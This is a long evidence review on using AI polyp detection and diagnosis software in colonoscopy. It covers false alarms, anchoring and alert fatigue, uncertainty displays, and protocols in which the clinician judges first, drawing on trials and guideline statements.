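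The unit should also record more than "non-neoplastic". It needs separate counts for normal lining, hyperplastic polyps of 5 mm or less in the rectum and sigmoid, hyperplastic polyps elsewhere, and adenomas. Different explanations predict different changes:

| What rises after adoption | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Adenomas and harmless polyps by similar proportions | Endoscopists see more of everything |
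| Mainly tiny hyperplastic polyps in the rectum and sigmoid | Endoscopists see more and remove what they could leave |
| Normal lining | Endoscopists mistake marked folds for polyps, or remove them out of caution or fear of blame |

Specimens of normal lining are the most informative about anchoring, but their rate is the hardest to measure because they are rare. If a unit has three such specimens per 100 colonoscopies before adoption, it needs about 780 colonoscopies per period to detect a doubling, even under the Poisson model. Smaller units would have to pool their results.

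Some normal specimens will come from real polyps that the forceps or the laboratory missed. Endoscopists can help identify these by photographing each site just before removal and noting whether the software had marked it with a box. A colleague can then view the photographs without the boxes, mixed with photographs of confirmed polyps, and judge whether there was anything to remove. If she often finds plain folds at marked sites but rarely at unmarked ones, the unit has good reason to suspect that the boxes are causing needless removals.

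## Choosing and setting up the system: false alarms and uncertain outputs

Before a unit can audit removals made with the software, it has to decide whether to use the software, how readily the software should mark tissue, how uncertainty should be displayed, and whether to turn on diagnostic labels as well as detection boxes. These decisions affect how often an endoscopist sees a box on normal tissue and how much weight she gives it.

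### Whether to use the software

Guideline panels have reached different conclusions about CADe from much the same evidence. The *BMJ* guideline *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) suggests that endoscopists should not use it routinely. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) voted 13 to 6 in favour of using it for screening and for follow-up of earlier polyps. Both recommendations are "weak", a formal grade meaning that well-informed patients and doctors could reasonably choose either way.

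Both panels relied on the 44 trials that Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled and on a simulation that followed 100,000 people in their sixties for ten years. Per 10,000 people, the simulation produced 71 colorectal cancers and 13 deaths with the software, compared with 82 cancers and 15 deaths without it. The software also put 635 more simulated people per 10,000 under surveillance, meaning repeat colonoscopies because of what the endoscopist had found. That is about 58 more people under surveillance for each cancer prevented.

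Harmless polyps add to the burden. In the trials, endoscopists found non-neoplastic polyps in 34.0% of patients with the software and 28.8% without it. For each cancer prevented in the simulation, roughly 30 to 50 more people would have a harmless polyp found and usually removed. (The lower figure uses the pooled relative increase of 11%, and the higher one uses the raw difference.)

The benefit is less certain than the burden. The simulation assumes that a higher adenoma detection rate prevents as much cancer when it comes from AI as when it comes from a better endoscopist. Clinical experts questioned this assumption in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), the final guidance for England. The link between detection rates and cancer comes from studies done before AI, when a high rate probably reflected good technique. The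 Joint Advisory Group for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy pointed out in NICE's *Draft Guidance Collated Comments* that an endoscopist who sees only half of the bowel lining has a low detection rate and also misses cancers in the other half. Software can raise her detection rate without showing her the other half. If this objection is right, the software prevents fewer than 11 cancers per 10,000, while the extra removals and repeat colonoscopies stay the same.

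The two panels differed mainly over values. The ESGE majority gave more weight to avoiding cancer, while the minority thought the benefit too small to justify more surveillance and overdiagnosis of non-neoplastic polyps. The *BMJ* panel, which included three patient partners, agreed with the minority.

In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) makes no recommendation for or against using these systems. The AGA cited very uncertain evidence and a close trade-off between desirable and undesirable effects, according to Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance* (2025). Benjamin Lebwohl, a guideline co-author, was confident that AI would lead to more removals and more colonoscopies but less sure how much cancer it would prevent, Becker's ASC reports in *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty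 remains*. The AGA adds that clinicians should not feel obliged to use the software.

In March 2026, NICE allowed health service units in England to use six CADe products for four years while the manufacturers collect more evidence. The permission excludes patients with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited cancer risk. NICE's committee noted that it had very little information on false positives. Its external reviewers replied that the limited data did not suggest a problem, and the committee concluded that endoscopists should identify false positives themselves.

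That conclusion is weak because, according to the reviewers, studies usually define a false positive as a disagreement between the software and the endoscopist. Such counts leave out the normal folds that she removes. The committee did ask for evidence on additional removals and changes to follow-up, which would help if researchers report removals of normal lining separately.

The Asia-Pacific position is also lukewarm. In *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening*, Koh, Li and colleagues (2025) report that 81.4% of voters accepted CADe as the preferred choice for screening, just above the 80% threshold for consensus. They mention false positives and over-reliance as drawbacks but don't quantify them. The vote took place in December 2023, before much of the evidence from ordinary practice was available.

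Only one of these bodies addresses anchoring directly. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a separate ESGE statement on training, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2025) give as an example of anchoring bias the overtreatment of normal lining that the AI has marked because of, say, an irregular light reflection. The example is an illustration rather than a finding, and the statement rests on expert opinion because the panel lacked prospective studies. The same description would fit an endoscopist who removed the tissue out of caution rather than because of anchoring.

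The best guide to whether CADe will help a unit is probably how many adenomas its endoscopists already find. Koh and colleagues say that CADe helps endoscopists with low detection rates the most, although NICE's reviewers found mixed evidence on skill and experience. A unit with high detection rates may gain little and still have to deal with the false alarms.

### How readily the software should mark tissue

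With a lower cut-off for drawing boxes, the system catches more lesions but also marks more normal folds. The best cut-off depends on how the endoscopist responds to the boxes.

Suppose a closer look takes an endoscopist five seconds, and finding an adenoma she would otherwise miss is worth ten extra minutes of procedure time. By the same reasoning as for removal, a look is worthwhile when the chance of an adenoma exceeds 5/(5 + 600), or about 0.8%. A well-set detector would therefore mark many places that are 99% likely to be normal, so a large number of false alarms doesn't by itself mean the cut-off is wrong. But the same cut-off is far too low for an endoscopist who treats each box as a reason to remove tissue, since the removal threshold in the earlier example was 10%.

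Reducing false alarms doesn't necessarily reduce needless removals either. In the earlier example, 100 of the 5,000 doubtful patches were neoplastic, and the software marked 60% of the neoplastic patches and 20% of the normal ones. Suppose a better product also marks 60% of the neoplastic patches but only 4% of the normal ones. The table shows what two endoscopists would do if both remove tissue when they think the chance of neoplasm is above 10%.

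| | Software marks 20% of normal patches | Software marks 4% of normal patches |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance that a marked patch is neoplastic | 5.8% | 23% |
| Normal patches removed by an endoscopist who weighs the box correctly | 0 | 196 |
| Normal patches removed by an endoscopist who counts the box twice | 980 | 196 |

The better product prevents most of the anchored endoscopist's needless removals. It also gives her colleague good reason to remove marked tissue, so the colleague removes 196 normal patches along with 60 neoplastic ones, which is worthwhile at stakes of nine to one. If endoscopists remove more normal tissue after an upgrade, it could therefore be because the boxes have become more informative, not because endoscopists have become more biased.

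Software can also show a mark only after it has lasted several frames. Suppose random noise triggers a mark on normal wall in 10% of frames. The chance of four marks in a row, starting from any given frame, is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the software detects a polyp in 48% of frames, the average in the study by Brand and colleagues, the chance is 0.48⁴, or about 5%. At 50 frames a second, a polyp that stays in view for a second or two will probably produce four marks in a row, while noise almost never will in that time.

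Real frames are less independent than this, because a fold that looks like a polyp in one frame usually looks like one in the next. A persistence rule therefore removes brief false boxes much better than it removes false boxes on folds that resemble polyps. In the test of the second version of GI Genius described earlier, a two-second rule would have removed all but one or two false boxes per patient. The remaining boxes are the most likely to lead to overtreatment, so the rule's main benefit is less distraction for the endoscopist.

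It can also hide some flat polyps, as Brand and colleagues found, and it makes each box appear later. With a half-second rule, the typical box would appear about one second after the polyp comes into view, instead of about half a second. That is still before most endoscopists have responded to the polyp, but with a two-second rule the box would no longer appear before they respond.

### Two systems with different false-alarm rates

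Manufacturers generally set the cut-off and any persistence rule, so a unit mostly chooses them by choosing a product. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared two products in over 3,000 patients. Their summary, *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy*, reports false-positive rates of 3.2% for System A and 0.6% for System B. If these are shares of video frames, a ten-minute withdrawal would include about 19 seconds of false boxes with System A and about 4 seconds with System B.

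| | Standard colonoscopy | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | – | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Adenoma detection rate | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |

Both systems had high sensitivity, but System A produced more false alarms. Endoscopists found adenomas in more patients than usual with System B, but not with System A. They also made fewer unnecessary removals with System B.

The researchers attribute System A's failure to alert fatigue. This is plausible but not proven, because the two products also differ in other ways, such as which polyps they mark and how soon. An experiment that varied only the cut-off of one product would be more convincing.

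Endoscopists with high detection rates did not improve with System A, and the researchers suggest that its false alarms disrupted their routines. These endoscopists might also have had little room to improve. If the same endoscopists improved with System B, that would favour the first explanation.

### How the system shows doubt

A detection box doesn't show how sure the software is, but a CADx system can show "no prediction" instead of a label. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, measured how often this happens with the third version of GI Genius. At four Danish centres, the software gave no prediction for 83 of 772 removed specimens, or 11%. The rate was 15% for polyps of 5 mm or less in the rectum and sigmoid, where endoscopists most need a diagnosis because they are allowed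 to leave harmless polyps in place.

Of these 83 specimens, 37 were adenomas and 25 were sessile serrated lesions, so most were not harmless. The software withheld a prediction for about 10% of the adenomas and serrated lesions in the study and about 15% of the other specimens. A withheld prediction should therefore lower the odds of an adenoma or serrated lesion by only about a third, and an endoscopist should rely mostly on what she already thought.

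Software could instead show a percentage. The number would need checking against pathology results, because a network's score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of neoplasm. A percentage is also a numeric anchor like those in the classic experiments, so it might strengthen the bias it was meant to reduce.

There is little evidence on how clinicians respond when a system shows uncertainty. In the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, endoscopists followed wavering labels much less than steady ones. But even the labels they rated as least confident were right 67% of the time. An endoscopist who ignored all of these labels would be more accurate than one who followed them only if her own diagnoses of the same lesions were right more than 67% of the time.

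Rainey and colleagues showed participants both a heatmap and a percentage confidence, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. No comparison group saw the verdict alone, so the displays may have helped somewhat or not at all. There is better evidence for withholding uncertain predictions, which is called selective prediction. It reduced the harm overall in the experiment described earlier, in which inaccurate predictions made clinicians less accurate.

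No colonoscopy experiment appears to have compared a box alone with the same box plus a percentage or an explanation. Such an experiment would have to report responses to right and wrong advice separately, as the invented figures below show. Discrimination here means the ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured as *d*′ from signal detection theory.

| Display | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Discrimination |
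|---|---|---|---|
| Bare box | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Box with a percentage | 63% | 22% | 1.1 |
| Box with an explanation | 78% | 25% | 1.4 |

When endoscopists see the percentage, they follow wrong advice about half as often, but only because they are more reluctant to follow any advice. They are no better at telling right advice from wrong. When they see the explanation, they reject more wrong advice and still follow nearly all the right advice.

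Experts who recommend explanations disagree about their purpose. Mori and colleagues list them among possible measures against over-reliance, while Koh and colleagues complain that without them doctors are less likely to follow CADx when it contradicts their own view. Explanations might reduce over-reliance if they help doctors recognize wrong advice, but they might lead doctors to follow CADx more often if they just make all advice more persuasive. Mori and colleagues also suggest making false alarms less prominent, but acknowledge that there is no established way to eliminate these biases.

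### Whether a diagnostic label spares normal tissue

CADx may not correct CADe's false alarms, because GI Genius has no label for normal lining. If CADe puts a box on a normal fold, the label "non-adenoma" could suggest to the endoscopist that she is looking at a hyperplastic polyp, and "adenoma" would reinforce the original mistake.

The Danish study gives an unusually direct count of normal tissue. Pathologists reported 34 of the 772 specimens as normal, about nine for every 100 colonoscopies done with the software. Lagström and colleagues point out that some of these will have come from real polyps that the forceps or the laboratory missed. They analysed only the group with AI, but the trial also had a group without it. Counting the normal specimens in that group would give strong evidence on whether the software increases removals of normal lining.

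The software in this study was poor at identifying harmless tissue. Excluding sessile serrated lesions, it gave a diagnosis for 120 specimens that were hyperplastic, normal or otherwise benign, and it called 90 of them adenomas. Among tiny polyps of the rectum and sigmoid, it correctly identified 93% of adenomas but only 33% of non-adenomas. An "adenoma" label there has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (0.93 divided by 0.67), so it should hardly change the endoscopist's mind, and she will overtreat if she takes it as a confident diagnosis.

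A "non-adenoma" label is more informative, because it reduces the odds of an adenoma to just over a fifth of what they were. But 26% of the tiny rectosigmoid polyps with that label were adenomas. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy accepts at most 10% for a device used to decide which polyps to leave in place.

This result depends on the patients as well as the software. About 63% of the tiny rectosigmoid polyps in the analysis were adenomas. If only 30% had been, about 8% of the same software's "non-adenoma" labels would have been wrong, and it would have met the American standard. The study also includes only polyps that endoscopists removed. If they left some obvious hyperplastic polyps in place, the study excluded polyps that the software may have labelled correctly, which makes its results look worse than they should. In an earlier study cited by Lagström and colleagues,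 GI Genius correctly identified 93% of non-adenomas, so neither study's figure will necessarily apply to a unit's own patients.

It matters more whether endoscopists make better decisions with the label than without it. *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Montreal study of 1,827 polyps of 5 mm or less in 966 patients. Thirty endoscopists, 17 of them trainees, diagnosed the polyps with or without CADx during routine work. They recognised 85.6% of adenomas with CADx and 83.8% without it, and were about equally good at recognising non-adenomas either way. Neither difference was statistically significant.

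The software alone recognised only 76.1% of adenomas, so the endoscopists must have overruled many of its wrong labels. This is some evidence that they did not trust the software blindly, but it also suggests that the labels added little to what the endoscopists could see for themselves.

The study was not randomised. Endoscopists could choose whether to use CADx when the room had it, and they may have chosen it for harder polyps. The researchers also checked every diagnosis against pathology, so the results measure the accuracy of the diagnoses, not how many polyps the endoscopists would have left in place. Koh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ten studies that comes closer to measuring that. Endoscopists could have avoided removing 58.4% of the polyps they predicted to be non-neoplastic with CADx and 55.4% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

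CADx may increase endoscopists' confidence more than their accuracy. Koh and colleagues describe a study by Barua and colleagues in which the share of diagnoses endoscopists made with high confidence rose from 74.2% to 92.6% with CADx, while the share of neoplastic polyps they recognised rose only from 88.4% to 90.4%. The European rule for leaving tiny polyps in place requires high confidence, so greater confidence could let endoscopists leave more harmless polyps alone. It could also lead them to leave adenomas behind if their accuracy doesn't keep up.

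A trial of leaving polyps in place would settle more than further accuracy studies. Antonelli and colleagues (2025) ran one, called PRACTICE, to test whether polyps can safely be left in place on the basis of AI-assisted diagnosis. Medtronic, which sells GI Genius, said in its comments on NICE's draft that the agency had overlooked this evidence. NICE's final guidance still restricts CADx to research, and the Asia-Pacific group also considers CADx not ready to determine whether a polyp needs removal.

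A unit that leaves polyps in place has no pathology report to check its decisions against. It would need to review images or recordings instead. *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* notes that European guidelines recommend such audits but that the best method is still unclear.

### Endoscopists who ignore the alarms

Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed Stanford endoscopists after a trial in which GI Genius had brought no improvement. In written comments, the endoscopists complained most often about false alarms on things such as bubbles. About 43% found the false boxes bothersome, and 57% had turned off the accompanying sound.

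About 72% of them wanted the software for all their colonoscopies, and more of them trusted it to detect polyps after the trial than before. Some suggested in interviews that they had wrongly dismissed boxes on real polyps as false alarms, which might help explain the trial's result. They were guessing after learning the result, but researchers could test the idea by checking recordings for boxed polyps that nobody removed.

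Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe. They reported that false alarms reduced their trust, took mental effort and sometimes led them to switch the software off. Their habits differed by career stage:

- Early-career endoscopists often responded to every box, even on tiny polyps at the lower end of the bowel that may not matter.
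- Those in mid-career learned to ignore false boxes and used the software as a backup.
- Most late-career endoscopists found the boxes distracting and stopped using it, though several tried it again every few months.

These patterns come from 13 people, so they are hypotheses to test in larger studies. Responding to a box also differs from removing tissue. But the early-career pattern could help explain why removals of harmless tissue rose so much among trainees in the trial by Lau and colleagues.

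Ignoring alarms is the opposite of anchoring. An endoscopist who no longer trusts the software's boxes gives them too little weight and may miss an adenoma. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion when it develops after someone has seen the software make mistakes.

The two failures can occur in the same unit, so general advice is risky. Telling everyone to be more sceptical of the boxes might help an early-career endoscopist who reacts to all of them but harm a colleague who already dismisses too many. Barkun and colleagues suggest that units track how endoscopists respond over time and that early-career endoscopists practise both with and without the software. A unit could also review the normal folds its endoscopists removed after a box appeared and the boxed polyps they left behind.

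### What the device documents ask of the user

The intended-use statements for these products leave clinicians to handle false alarms. NICE's 2025 committee papers reproduce statements that the user should not rely solely on ENDO-AID to detect abnormalities, and that GI Genius is not intended to replace the endoscopist's assessment or laboratory examination. Under the MAGENTIQ-COLO statement, the endoscopist is expected to assess each marked region independently. None of the statements sets a maximum number of false alarms or explains how to avoid over-reliance.

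NICE also asks staff in the UK to report problems with medical devices to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency through its Yellow Card scheme. If an endoscopist removes a normal fold that the software marked and the patient bleeds, the bleed could be reported as an ordinary complication of polypectomy, with no mention of the software. The regulator will learn about the false alarm only if the unit has recorded it.

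## Forming one's own judgement before seeing the machine's

Some device documents include instructions for the endoscopist to assess each marked region independently, but this is hard once the software's answer is on the screen. A common proposal is for clinicians to judge first and look at the advice afterwards. This is one form of cognitive forcing, a step built into the work that makes the user think before accepting advice.

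The full procedure has five steps. The clinician first examines the tissue without seeing the software's output. She commits to an answer by saying it aloud or entering it, ideally with a rough probability. She then looks at the output. If it differs from her answer, she re-examines the tissue to try to find out why. Finally, she or a nurse records any change of answer, which also gives the unit the data it needs to count negative consultations.

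### Why the order might matter

Both main theories of anchoring predict that judging first helps. In one, people adjust too little from a starting point, so an endoscopist who has already called a fold normal starts from "normal" rather than "polyp". In the other, a suggestion makes people look for evidence that fits it, so she has at least noted the fold's smooth, regular surface before the software prompts her to look for redness.

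However, her own first answer can also become an anchor. If she has said "normal" in front of a nurse, she may be reluctant to take it back. Suppose she thinks a patch has a 7% chance of being neoplastic and decides to leave it, because her threshold for removal is 10%. The software then gives a warning that is three times as likely for neoplastic tissue as for normal tissue. Her estimate should rise to about 18%, and she should remove the patch. If she ignores the warning, she may leave a neoplasm in place.

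Clinging to her first answer would do no harm with the fold from the earlier example, which she should leave alone with or without the warning. But it could also lead to overtreatment if she first judges a harmless polyp to be an adenoma and then disregards the correct label.

### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle next to those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight entered provisional answers before clicking a button to reveal the output, and could then revise them.

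| | AI shown with the X-ray | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Correct answers | 91% | 90% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had marked | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Rated the AI as useful | 36% of X-rays | 17% of X-rays |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree.

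The overall differences are small partly because only about 7% of the findings were present, so everyone agreed that most were absent. The difference in agreement was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Answering first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. It didn't take them noticeably longer, but times varied so much that a study of this size could have missed a real difference.

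The triangles give a more direct test of anchoring. A finding that scores 59% is almost as likely to be present as one that scores 60%, and the radiologists could see both scores, but only the second finding got a triangle. At that cut-off, the share of findings that radiologists reported jumped by 24 percentage points when they saw the output from the start and by 11 points when they answered first. Radiologists who had already taken the score into account had little reason to react to the triangle, except perhaps as a hint about how to read an unfamiliar scale. Part of both jumps may reflect chance differences between the findings on either side of the cut-off, since the radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers. But the difference between the groups is good evidence that an early mark influences experts more than its information justifies.

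In the same experiment, the eight radiologists who answered first mostly stuck to their own answers. They revised only 70 of 10,560, and when they initially disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds about 5% of the time.

They should have changed their minds more often. The AI was right on 94% of the findings, while these radiologists were right on 90% and agreed with it on 89%. When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. (The standard of truth here is the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists, which could itself be wrong.)

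Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort. The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output often spent little time on that output and felt it slowed them down. Those who saw it from the start were more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, which suggests they took the disagreement more seriously.

A yes-or-no answer can also miss a small change in judgement, because someone whose estimate rises from 20% to 40% still answers "no". Pathologists who gave numerical estimates in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues moved much further, with an average normalised weight of advice of 0.51.

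### Making people think before they accept advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting AI advice in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the simple designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. There were three forcing designs. In one, participants answered first and could then revise; in another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion; and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

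When the AI was wrong, participants picked the same wrong ingredient as the AI 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They picked the right one 8% and 27% of the time, respectively. People who had no AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the forcing designs prevented slightly less than half of the loss in accuracy.

Across all the questions, though, participants picked the right ingredient about equally often with the simple and forcing designs (56% and 57%). Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, so these averages imply that it lowered accuracy by about five points where the AI was right. The balance could be different in colonoscopy, where most boxes are false alarms but a missed adenoma is worse than a needless removal.

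The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a short wait. Participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on the full task than the others did, but both groups improved at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

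Forcing steps don't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI advice about the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out one's own. In colonoscopy, adding gas to a marked fold is an easy check of this kind, which may be a reason for optimism.

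### Newer tests with doctors

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which judging first did not protect doctors from a failing AI. Forty-eight participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

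Half the participants heard each recording and answered before seeing the AI's classification, and half saw the classification first. Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the classification got 52% correct, compared with 65% for the others. Their initial answers had not become less accurate over the experiment, so they must have changed many correct answers after seeing the AI's.

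They also became less confident in their first answers, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's reported accuracy may have led participants to question themselves rather than the software. Only six of the 48 reported noticing the decline without being asked. The last block also had mismatched sound and pictures, which makes its results hard to interpret. Few clinical tools fail this completely.

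These participants and Fogliato's radiologists made opposite mistakes. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and rarely changed their minds, while nearly half of the people judging heart sounds had no professional experience. A first answer may protect a clinician only if she has some confidence in it. If so, answering first would help trainees least, although they may be the most easily swayed. But the two experiments differed in many other ways.

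In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared doctors who answered written cases before seeing an AI's analysis with doctors who saw the analysis first. The AI was a customised version of GPT-4, a language model. The 27 doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85% on average, and the 43 who answered first scored 82%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for answering first to an 8-point advantage for seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher.

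The trial changed the model's input as well as the order. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model's output shifted towards those answers. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. The doctors who answered first therefore received a less independent second opinion. Polyp software shouldn't have this problem, because it analyses the image without receiving the endoscopist's opinion.

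Doctors who answer first can still make good use of advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then saw an AI's suggestions. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, although they sometimes gave up right ones. Fogliato's radiologists corrected at most about 8% of theirs. One possible reason is that a language model can give arguments for its answer, whereas the radiologists saw only a score and a triangle.

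In *Bridging the experience gap*, Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026) randomised 32 junior anaesthetists to work alone or with a language model that they consulted after making an independent decision. The trial can't show what deciding first contributes, because no group saw the model's advice before deciding. Any benefit could come from the advice alone.

There is reasonably good evidence that judging first reduces the influence of advice, but only weak evidence that it makes clinicians more accurate. Judging first is most likely to help when the advice is often wrong and the clinician's own judgement is good.

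### What ophthalmologists thought of it

Clinicians also have to be willing to use the procedure. For *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark and watched three of them work for about four hours each. The hospital had used software since 2018 to screen photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from high blood sugar. The software outlines possible lesions in black and gives each photograph a green, yellow or red border, depending on how many it finds. It detects only bleeding and small bulges in the blood vessels.

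When every photograph of a patient had a green border, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of about 15. A quicker look might be reasonable if the software rarely misses those two signs, but a green border is no evidence against other diseases. One doctor recalled a green-bordered photograph that showed a large tumour. The doctors also complained that the software marked harmless pigment as lesions, and two were unsure what the colours meant.

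Bach and colleagues then built three measures against anchoring into a prototype:

- **Hear the story first:** the prototype hides the software's output until the doctor has viewed the original photographs and entered a diagnosis.
- **Justify the decision:** a doctor who reports an abnormality has to write down her reasons before she sees the output.
- **Consider the opposite:** if the doctor finds nothing but the software has marked something, the prototype shows her the marks so that she can reconsider.

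Six ophthalmologists tried the prototype. Three believed it would make them more accurate but slower, and three couldn't imagine it making their diagnoses more accurate. Two who used the coloured borders as an overview disliked losing them at the start. All six worried about the time it would take to write down reasons, but all thought the measures could help inexperienced colleagues learn.

Four of the six participants thought considering the opposite would be the most useful measure for avoiding missed lesions, although several felt the software would be checking up on them. The study asked for opinions and didn't count errors, so it doesn't show that any of the three measures reduces anchoring. The participants also saw all three in one prototype, which makes it hard to separate their reactions to each.

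The doctors' favourite measure would not prevent overtreatment, because it applies only when the doctor has found nothing. It could even lead her to accept a false mark that she had correctly overlooked. To protect healthy tissue, the prompt would have to appear when she is about to treat, and require her to describe what she would expect to see if the tissue were normal. The second measure comes closer because it requires reasons when a doctor reports an abnormality, but it was also the one the doctors worried most would slow them down.

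One participant liked the idea of using the measures occasionally to stay alert, and Bach and colleagues recommend turning them on periodically instead of constantly. An endoscopy unit could use them for a sample of its lists.

### What an endoscopist can do at a flagged spot

Detection software is meant to show the endoscopist polyps she may not have noticed, so it can't wait for her to judge a spot before drawing a box around it. She could inspect the whole bowel without boxes and then again with them, but that would roughly double the inspection time.

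The diagnostic label can wait, because she has already found the lesion by the time she needs it. A short protocol for a flagged spot could be:

1. **Wash it.** This clears away bubbles, mucus and faeces.
2. **Inflate the bowel.** A fold will often flatten when she adds gas, while a polyp should remain.
3. **Inspect it under enhanced light.** She should look for signs of normal lining as well as signs of a polyp.
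4. **Name it.** She tells the nurse whether it is normal lining, a hyperplastic polyp, a serrated lesion or an adenoma, or that she is unsure, and how confident she is.
5. **View the label.** She does this only if she thinks there is a lesion. If the label disagrees with her, she looks again, decides, and has the nurse note any change.

If she judges the spot to be normal lining in step 4, she moves on without looking at the label, because neither of GI Genius's two diagnoses covers normal lining.

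No trial appears to have tested this sequence. Endoscopists already use its parts, but in the video experiment by van Berkel and colleagues they often left out gas or enhanced imaging when the mark was on a wrinkled wall, so a fixed routine would change what many of them do. They don't need every step for an obvious polyp or for a box on a bubble that disappears by itself.

The protocol can't remove the influence of the box, because she has already seen it and knows that something may be there. Looking for signs of normal lining in step 3 is meant to counter that influence. According to Bach and colleagues, experiments outside medicine have shown that considering the opposite reduces anchoring.

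In step 5, she should be allowed to change her answer without pointing to a new visible feature, because a reliable label is evidence even when she can't see what it was based on. How much weight it deserves depends on how well the software performs on the unit's own patients. In the Danish study described earlier, "non-adenoma" labels deserved far more weight than "adenoma" labels.

Some systems show the label automatically when the camera is steady, which is the main practical obstacle to using the protocol. A unit that wants to use it needs a way to hide the label until the nurse has recorded the endoscopist's answer. The unit should check that a system allows this before buying it, because asking endoscopists to ignore a label on the screen is unlikely to work.

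### Requiring the clinician and the software to agree

When the endoscopist and the software disagree about a polyp, a unit can send it to the laboratory instead of asking her to decide. Under this rule, optical diagnosis replaces pathology only if the two agree. Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025), in *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, tested the rule on records from their hospital in Montreal. They compared 439 polyps of 5 mm or less that endoscopists had diagnosed with CADx and 378 diagnosed without it.

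Endoscopists agreed with the software on 326 of the 439 polyps (74%). Their diagnoses of these polyps were 82.8% accurate, compared with 76.7% for all the polyps diagnosed without CADx. The difference was statistically significant, but the comparison favours the rule because it leaves out the other 113 polyps, which were probably harder to diagnose than average, and leaves out none from the group diagnosed without CADx.

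Endoscopists without software could also send the quarter of polyps they were least sure about to the laboratory. If they were right on, say, 55% of those, they would be about 84% accurate on the rest, slightly better than the agreement rule. A fairer test would compare the rule with unaided diagnoses that endoscopists made with high confidence.

Staff in Montreal recorded the software's output first, and the endoscopist gave her diagnosis after seeing it. Her agreement may have been partly due to the label, so it confirms the software's output less strongly than an independent diagnosis would have.

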